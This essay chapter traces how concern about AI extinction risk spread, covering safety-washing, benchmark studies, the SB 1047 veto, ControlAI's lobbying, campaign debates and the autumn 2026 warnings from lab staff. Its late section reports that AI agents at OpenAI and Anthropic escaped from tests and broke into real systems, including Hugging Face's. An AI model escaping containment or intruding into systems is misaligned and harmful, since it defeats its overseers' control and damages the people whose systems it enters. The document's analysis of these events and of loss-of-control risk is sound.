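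If Scholl was right, the people blurring the message were less like confused fans than like Chapman's sociopaths, who sell a smoother version of whatever the geeks have made. But safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. In response to *Beware safety-washing*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to making AI safe. The writer also thought that teaching an AI not to be hateful today was relevant to keeping it harmless later, so a company that called this safety work might be sincere.

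The word "safe" became much more common on OpenAI's website. Wilfley and colleagues counted it and its variants 64 times in the company's articles from 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so they would rise if the company simply published more, and starting in 2022 exaggerates the growth, since the count for 2019 was 121. But the gap between the two words is too large for either problem to explain. The counts can't show whether OpenAI's safety work grew as fast as its writing about safety.

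Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, devised a test for one form of safetywashing. Developers measure safety with benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score well on these benchmarks because they are safer or just because they are more capable. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on its results in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

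| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Is as accurate as it is confident | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
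| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams, which are meant to test the same thing, is 81.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model, raise its scores on the first three tests and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, but it would have improved anyway. Larger models did worse on the last two tests, so a rising score on those would mean that someone had worked on the problem.

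The models in this study are long out of date, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found other weaknesses. The main or only result in 79% of them was a pass rate, which counts a rude answer and a recipe for a weapon as equal failures. 81% tested only for dangers that researchers already understood, such as offensive language or familiar tricks for getting round safeguards, and only two tested for kinds of behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

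## 2024 to June 2026: official support weakens and a popular movement forms

In 2023 a politician could gain respect by taking AI risk seriously. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Over the next fifteen months much of this official support disappeared.

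The downturn is a rough natural test of why people had endorsed AI risk. Bianca, the podcaster who repeats whatever her guests believe, should have stopped talking about it by early 2025, while Ruth, the actuary who studied the argument, should have continued unless someone rebutted it.

### How official support weakened

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement "died". His Bloomberg column also ran in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). Cowen thought the movement had peaked with the pause letter of March 2023. Since then, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer had published plans that put staying ahead of China first, and the labs had competed to release better models. Stock markets were also at record highs, which he would not expect if the end of the world were near. Share prices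 are a weak guide to extinction risk, though, because an investor who bet on it could not collect. In *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he quoted a milder line from the column, in which he wrote that safety work would continue but "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #65* that such a claim had rarely been worse timed. In the same two weeks, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI resigned, and governments met in Seoul for a second safety summit. One of the two leaders complained publicly that OpenAI neglected safety. Cowen noted that he had drafted the column before some of the trouble at OpenAI.

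The next setback was in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024 after the legislature had passed it. The bill, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

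In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that "those who say there's no problem here to solve" were wrong. He objected to the bill's method. It selected models by their cost and the computing power behind them, so a small specialised model might be dangerous and escape the rules, while even the most basic uses of a large one would face strict standards. Wiener answered, in a press release from the Office of Senator Wiener, that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom's stated concern seems to have been more than an attempt to please the industry, because exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill of Wiener's, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

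The change of tone was sharper at the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. The hosts had already dropped "safety" from its title. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase The Spectator put at the top of its transcript. Vance argued that restrictions would protect the industry's leading companies and paralyse a promising technology.

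Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. Britain also refused, while 61 countries and regional blocs signed, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. Signing or refusing was a poor measure of anyone's opinion of AI risk, because the statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. Vance's speech is better evidence that AI risk had lost standing with the American government.

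Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though much of its safety work continued. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promising that the institute's work "won't change". The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would study serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. Bias was never part of AI risk, so dropping it did not weaken the cause. The announcement did not mention loss of control among its examples, but that July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

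### Who dropped the position

A person's retreat from endorsing AI risk is good evidence that they were following fashion only if they had endorsed it before and dropped it without meeting a better argument. Neither Vance nor Schumer had clearly endorsed it, so their cases don't qualify. Much of the decline in official support came from new people taking office, especially the Trump administration in January 2025. People whose earlier positions are on record make a better comparison.

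| | Earlier position | During the downturn | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | Signed the extinction statement | Backed SB 1047 and kept warning | Their public reputations now depended partly on the warning |
| Musk | Warned from 2014, signed the pause letter | Backed SB 1047, though it would have covered his own AI company | Rules might also have slowed his rivals |
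| Altman | Signed the extinction statement, asked the Senate for licensing | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and he argued against government approval of new models | Commercial interest, or fear of falling behind China |
| Bostrom | Wrote *Superintelligence* | Published a book about a future in which AI goes well | He had changed the question |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Signed the pause letter | Predicted that AI would add little to economic growth | He may never have endorsed AI risk |
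| Britain's Labour Party | Promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024 | Had not delivered them by May 2026 | It wanted investment and good relations with Washington |

Cowen cited Acemoglu and Bostrom as signs that thinkers were moving on, but neither is a clear case. Many people signed the pause letter because they worried about jobs or misinformation, and someone can worry about both while expecting AI to do little for growth. In his book, Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives if superintelligence solved their practical problems, which doesn't commit him to thinking it will. Cowen also said that Bostrom's institute had closed for unknown reasons. The institute blamed years of administrative conflict with its Oxford faculty.

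Altman is the clearest example of someone who may have retreated from his earlier position on AI risk. In May 2025, two years after asking senators for licensing, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. No new argument about AI's goals had appeared in between, but the politics had changed, and a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had nearly caught up with the American labs. Altman had dropped a policy, and he could consistently have thought that AI was as dangerous as before and that licensing would do more harm than he had once believed. Perhaps little had changed except what agreeing about the risk would require of OpenAI. The company opposed a bill that would have placed obligations on it, which the one-sentence statement Altman had signed did not do.

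Other people said less in public, some of them by choice. In a comment on *AI #35*, one of Mowshowitz's newsletters from 2023, a reader recalled that effective altruists in AI policy used to tell him the "pragmatists" among them supported strong regulation but weren't allowed to say so, and would speak up when the time was right. An outsider can't tell a pragmatist who is waiting from a Bianca who has lost interest. Holding government office can also keep people quiet. Viscount Camrose, Britain's minister for AI until 2024, later signed a statement on superintelligence that would have been hard for a serving minister to sign.

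Some may also have changed their minds for good reasons. The labs trained models well beyond GPT-4, where the pause letter had asked them to stop, and no catastrophe followed. Anyone who had expected disaster from the next generation should have become less worried.

Keeping the position is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Yudkowsky's friends continued to respect him for it, so the downturn hardly tested him. Musk had more to lose, but in February 2025, while working for the Trump administration, he still put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at 20%. The downturn exposed few individuals who had endorsed the position because it was fashionable, partly because those most likely to have done so had left little on record to retract.

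### A bestseller and its critics

MIRI had spent most of its history trying to persuade researchers. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They made the familiar argument about mistaken goals, and stressed that companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with. They wanted an international ban, enforced by military action if necessary.

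The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry praised it. So did Bruce Schneier, who had co-written an essay hostile to AI doomsayers in 2023 and now called the book sober and the risks real. Reviewers were divided, including those who already worried about AI. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was disappointed by the arguments and thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones.

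Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case rested on stories that no observation could refute. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. One reader objected that they accepted only empirical evidence. Both sides have a point, since nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before it exists, but believers in any prophecy could make the same excuse. The three also remarked that the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer and no text that united it. Hanson had worried in 2019 that believers might share a conclusion but not their reasons for it, and his worry evidently still applied.

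Two of the earliest supporters put their most extreme claim in the title of a book written for the largest audience they had ever had. This runs against the dilution argument, which holds that popularity makes a message vaguer. The short book left out some detail, but readers could still clearly distinguish its subject from problems such as biased hiring software.

### A prince, a rapper and Steve Bannon

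On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its third famous text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported more than 1,300 signatures early on.

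Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again. Arab News' *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* also lists more unusual signatories: Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the singer will.i.am, the businessman Richard Branson and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed too.

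This text was nearly as short as the 2023 extinction statement, but like that year's pause letter, it made a demand that the labs could visibly refuse. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, but they did not sign this one.

The signers did not fully agree on what they had asked for. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) both reported a call for a ban, but Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* includes his comment and one from Prince Harry, who wrote that AI should serve humanity and not replace it, which a person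 could believe without thinking extinction at all likely. The organisers' introduction mentioned extinction along with lost jobs, freedom and dignity, so again one could not tell from a signature which danger had moved the signer.

Specialists endorsed the position first and entertainers later, which resembles Simmel's account of how fashions spread. But imitation within one social circle does not easily explain why both Bannon and Rice endorsed it, since they do not copy each other's opinions and Bannon was contradicting a White House run by his allies.

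Their agreement isn't necessarily strong evidence of AI risk. If two signers had each studied the argument separately, and each signature were three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, the legislator who starts with odds of 1 to 9 should raise them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If both had signed because they trusted Hinton, whose opinion she had already taken into account, their names should barely change her odds. Political opponents can form almost all their views independently and still get a particular belief from the same scientist, deferring to researchers as Owen the pharmacist does. The signers' political mix did make it harder to dismiss concern about superintelligence as one party's issue.

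### What the parliamentarians signed

In December 2024 ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began emailing British parliamentarians. It had no contacts in Parliament and about three policy advisers to do the work. The advisers explained the risk of extinction to each politician who agreed to meet them and asked for a public signature.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed, 93 from the Commons or the Lords and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If each meeting was with a different person, that accounts for at most about 78 of the 125, so many probably signed by email or were sympathetic before anyone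 briefed them.

The same analysis compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, had won over about 45 parliamentarians a year, and ControlAI about twice as many. The comparison favors ControlAI somewhat, because backing a whole bill commits a politician to more than signing four sentences. The analysts also disclosed that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found.

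ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement*, which they signed, first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That sentence is true whether or not the people making the call are right. The statement then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

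A signer therefore accepts that superintelligence is a security threat, which is close to AI risk, but attributes the claim about extinction to other people. lgonza and the co-author counted the signatures as recognition of extinction risk, which goes a little further than the text. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) more exactly described a coalition that recognised superintelligence as a national security threat. The text also doesn't mention ControlAI's main aim. *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for banning the deliberate development of superintelligence and for licensing advanced AI, and a politician could sign the statement while opposing both.

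Some signers did go further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. His 11 co-sponsors included John McDonnell from the left of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne from the right of the Conservatives. (Sobel later introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence outright, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.)

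It is hard to say whether the parliamentarians reasoned for themselves or deferred to others. Many had never heard of the subject before the meeting, and nobody masters the argument for AI risk in one briefing, so most of them were probably in Owen's position. Nobody has tested whether an equally well-prepared lobbyist could get the same politicians to sign a statement that the danger is imaginary. If half of them signed that too, ControlAI's success would mainly reflect how agreeable politicians are. The AI industry had better access to ministers: lgonza and the co-author found 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI.

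### Alfour's case against respectability

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, drew a lesson from these results for everyone else working on AI policy. He recalled experts warning him that he could not talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence, because these topics were supposedly too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without looking extreme. The experts advised him to discuss "current issues" instead. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported the campaign.

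In Alfour's experience, most politicians had never heard the argument, and someone only had to get their attention and tell them. He thought most policy organisations mistakenly behaved as if politicians had heard it and needed persuading, which made the organisations anxious about seeming respectable.

Soares had made a related point in June 2025 in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He quoted politicians such as Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, who objected to AI rules because they would entrench big companies or help China, and concluded that they had mistaken SB 1047 for an ordinary attempt by an industry to write its own regulations. He didn't blame them, because he thought people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. But misunderstanding doesn't explain Newsom's veto, since he knew the bill was about catastrophe.

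The British figures refute the prediction that politicians wouldn't listen, but they are weaker evidence that respectability doesn't matter. ControlAI's advisers spoke plainly in meetings, but the text they asked politicians to sign was highly respectable: it opens with Nobel Prize winners and talks about national security. Its first sentence borrows from the 2023 extinction statement, so Alfour's campaign benefited from a respectability cascade started by others.

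### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thought campaigners should not try to build a popular movement at all. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, made the dilution argument about AI risk in more detail than anyone had before.

He first argued that magazine covers about loss of control had not produced a political following, so organisers would have to recruit people who were angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general, and these recruits would bring their own priorities. When organisers struggled to explain what to demand about superintelligence, supporters would turn to easier demands and forget about extinction.

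Technical change also makes it harder to sustain a movement about AI risk. A movement holds together by asking for the same thing year after year, as the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did, but the right policy for AI keeps changing. A movement formed in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been demanding something unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can change their demand from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI is falling.

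Leicht also thought that a movement would weaken two advantages the cause already had. One was public support that politicians believed was genuine. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after opposition from Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Leicht argued that the opposition succeeded because nobody could dismiss it as the creation of wealthy donors. The other was the credibility of experts, who would share the blame for anything foolish that protesters did. He acknowledged that research on environmental protest suggests radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell the two apart. He preferred small groups with narrow causes, such as the youth organisation Encode.

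ControlAI's publicity illustrates the first danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. Opponents can now question whether the maker of any popular video about AI risk believes its message, although paying for attention is ordinary advertising and a good argument may convince viewers regardless of who paid for it.

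### McCoy and Sherman's answer

Alex McCoy organises on the left for Humans First, a political advocacy group. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he described Leicht's attitude as a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will pass laws on AI sooner or later, and that whichever groups are organised by then will shape them. Leading the Future, a network of political funds with backing from AI executives and investors, claimed to have raised $140 million. McCoy thinks people with good arguments cannot match that money unless they join forces with voters worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He blames all these problems on a few billionaires whom nobody can hold to account.

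John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* and now runs the AI Risk Network. Extinction is his main concern too, but he thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to the subject, starting with whatever already frightens people.

The small size of the protests supports them. In March 2026 marchers gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to ask the head of each lab to commit to a pause if all the other labs did. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, in a city famous for its protests. McCoy said that talk of extinction among rich technologists would never bring out a crowd.

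In 2025 the research group Seismic asked people to rank their concerns about AI, and extinction came last in every demographic group. Leicht's side sees this as the reason a broad coalition would drop extinction risk, since a leader who has to trade away one demand will choose the one that members care about least. *Transformer*'s writer concluded instead that an issue in last place needs allies to get into a law at all. The ranking measures only how concerned people are about each problem relative to the others, and people who talk about other problems may still "believe in Skynet", as McCoy put it, referring to the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

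Sherman's own career is evidence for Leicht's argument. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want the labs closed. The organisation behind the extinction statement had risked its credibility by hiring someone for his ability to reach ordinary people. In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's home, *Transformer*'s writer argued that organised politics gives frightened people something better to do than violence. Leicht's supporters could see the same attack as a sign of how easily the public might confuse experts with extremists.

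Keeping the public out also harms reasoning. When a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes, the most common complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". One reader who replied to Transformer described joining AI safety organisations as an outsider and being made to feel crazy for doubting the predictions of doom. That is one anonymous complaint, but an organisation that treats doubters this way will lose the people most likely to notice its errors.

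Another reader disputed McCoy's claim that the problems are symptoms of one disease. If AI takes people's jobs, the owners of AI companies become more powerful, but if people lose control of AI, the owners lose control too. A law that broke up the companies might solve the first problem without affecting the second. This is the most convincing version of the dilution argument, because it shows that even careful newcomers can change the message if they want something different. A third reader feared that McCoy's choice of causes would make AI risk a left-wing issue and lose the support of the populist right, which had just helped to defeat the ban on state laws.

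ControlAI's figures allow a small comparison of lobbying and mass mobilisation. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signature. Its advisers got a signature in about half their meetings with politicians who weren't already supporters. A few well-informed people therefore collected signatures more efficiently than the email campaign did. McCoy would answer that signatures don't pass laws, and that politicians vote for what they think will keep them in office.

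Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) noted that striking Hollywood writers, neighbours fighting a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence had little in common. By June 2026 the superintelligence statement was the best evidence that one demand could attract people from across the political spectrum without turning into a list of everybody's grievances. But its signers had only had to add their names, and none had yet had to give up a law they wanted more for the sake of the statement's demand.

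## July to December 2026: AI risk reaches the general public

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the major labs to consider pausing together, because AI might soon be able to improve itself faster than society could manage the risks. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

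### The employees' letter

Pacing the Frontier (2026), a signed statement, said that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. It described "a real risk" that AI would then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that advance.

The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz praised this wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because people could sign without believing that the time for a slowdown had come or endorsing a particular view of the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed although he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao thought humanity had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American,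 wanted American backing for the sake of the free world's liberties. The letter comes close to describing AI risk because it mentions a loss of control, but it doesn't mention extinction or the possibility that the loss might be permanent.

Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Amodei had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, which would have stopped his company's work, but this one required nothing of Anthropic. Mowshowitz also reproduced Andrew Trask's count of first-day signatures, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google's AI division. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they probably include lawyers and salespeople, and the share among researchers may be much higher. The count doesn't show whether the 96% who had not signed disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw the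 letter.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he had signed the letter to help establish common knowledge that labs might need a way to coordinate. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had hoped for something similar. But neither the letter nor the break-in at Hugging Face made AI risk a topic of everyday conversation.

### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed the same fear to him in private.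 Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes much of the thread.

Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on it, and that private companies should not take such a decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse the labs of faking the work. He later told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

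The thread had more than 100 million views by the next morning and about 170 million within a week. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike had when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read the thread. Yudkowsky, who had been giving the warning for more than 20 years, named the date "Coxon Day", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

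Replies from two specialists made the story bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported his statement.

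Within days Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the labs to slow down together. Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly backed him, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, so this was a new concession from the other three. But paddo described the essay as a plan to keep building, and Understanding AI noted that the leaders were most willing to slow down if their rivals did the same.

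### From September to early December

Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon both called for tight restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Their demands differed, as TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* explains. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI altogether. The United States probably could not cut China off and also persuade it to sign Sanders's treaty.

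The same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. While Sanders was still drafting the bill, Noahpinion reported that it would include 20-year prison sentences.

The White House was hostile at first, and Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". But by 1 October newspapers were explaining the terms of a White House accord on AI, and a week later Jay Clayton was in charge of a new federal AI task force. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, called the appointment a great relief.

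The labs kept developing AI. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. That month, Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block risky training, and Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, but his bill had not become law.

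### Who spoke up, and what reasons they gave

Lab staff gave reasons that came from their own work. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless governments or labs intervened. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said more senior people in the field tended to be more worried.

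Amodei gave the fullest explanation of any executive. He said the Hugging Face break-in and the prospect of AI improving itself had convinced him in recent months that investing in safety was not enough. Both reasons concern AI itself rather than who else had spoken. Outside the labs, many executives were unmoved. Sean Byrnes, who coaches the heads of young technology companies, met about a dozen of them that Thursday, and none took the threat to humanity seriously. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that they see AI make mistakes every day.

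Legislators mostly cited other people. Sanders deferred to "the very people building this technology," who he argued had admitted the danger. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session because too few members of Congress were paying attention, but she did not say what AI might do. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat already sponsoring AI bills, said people kept sending him the article and asking what Congress was doing. Former president Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the issue.

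Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the exception. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already persuaded him when Coxon resigned. Casar then declared an emergency. The book is the most confrontational text MIRI has produced, so its success with him gives some support to Alfour's view that politicians only need somebody to tell them plainly.

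At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in October, senators showed they could follow part of the argument. According to a summary by an observer who posts as Tenobrus, which Mowshowitz published, they reasoned that developers sometimes don't know what today's models are doing. If those models build the next ones, and people have to ask the models to explain the results, people will understand each generation less than the last. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make this kind of self-improvement illegal. Another argued that there was no real race with China, because its government controls society too tightly to let such systems get out of control. A colleague replied that China isn't concerned with human life.

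These senators gave reasons that someone could dispute, as Ruth the actuary could. Still, staff often write a senator's questions, and Tenobrus, who was delighted by the hearing, may have remembered the best ones. The senators also did not necessarily mean extinction when they talked about loss of control and loss of life.

Entertainers gave the least substantial reasons for concern. The singer Sheryl Crow asked how leaders could "choose their trillions over their own children", which is a complaint about greed. Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night television host, wondered why people weren't taking the problem more seriously and guessed that it was too much to take in. A reporter from the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about extinction. The podcaster Joe Rogan did more to convey the argument by interviewing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had resigned over safety. In Kerry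 Vaughan's terms, a long conversation preserves far more of an idea than a celebrity's post does.

The clergy mostly answered questions. Christopher Benek, a minister in Miami, had published a guide to AI for church leaders the previous December. At Bible study on the day after Coxon's posts, several people asked him about AI. One of his worship leaders told him it felt "next level because it's everywhere in the press now". For people who had heard such warnings before, the change was the amount of press coverage. Vice President JD Vance had also used religious language, calling AI "kind of satanic", but he was talking about chatbots that flatter their users.

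Two parents approached Gottheimer at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. Shammas (2026) reported in *Parents confront a new fear* that Molly Kinder stopped abruptly in the street when she read the insiders' posts on her walk home from her children's school. Their fear was real, but being frightened or asking a question is not yet an endorsement. People who passed on the warning also meant different things by it. Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit, sent friends a clip of Coxon to support her view that people trust AI too much and should use it less. Some agreed, and others thought she was "the weird friend".

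### Kuran's theory of hidden preferences

Mowshowitz described the autumn's events as a preference cascade. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many East Germans disliked their government but supported it in public, partly from fear and partly because they believed their neighbours were loyal. Kuran called this preference falsification. When a few people protested and the police did not stop them, others discovered that they were not alone and joined in, and each new protester made it safer for the next to join. The government lost its public support within weeks, although private opinion may have changed very little. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later, only about 5% said they had expected the revolution.

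Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers at a lab privately think AI could kill everyone. Each of them guesses that only five colleagues agree, and each would speak up only if they thought at least 20 did, so nobody speaks. If a survey reveals the true number, all 40 can speak the next day without anyone having changed their mind. If only 15 were worried, the same survey would have no effect. A preference cascade therefore needs many people who hide the view and a general belief that few people hold it.

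People can also start saying the same thing at the same time because they have seen the same evidence, or because the news is covering the topic heavily. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Preference cascade | New evidence | Media contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A jump when people learn how many others agree | A jump when news arrives about AI itself | A jump when coverage does, fading when it ends |
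| Who moves first | Long-standing believers with the least to lose | People best placed to understand the evidence | People with large audiences, then their followers |
| Private opinion beforehand | Worried but silent | Not yet convinced | Little opinion at all |

### Was it a preference cascade?

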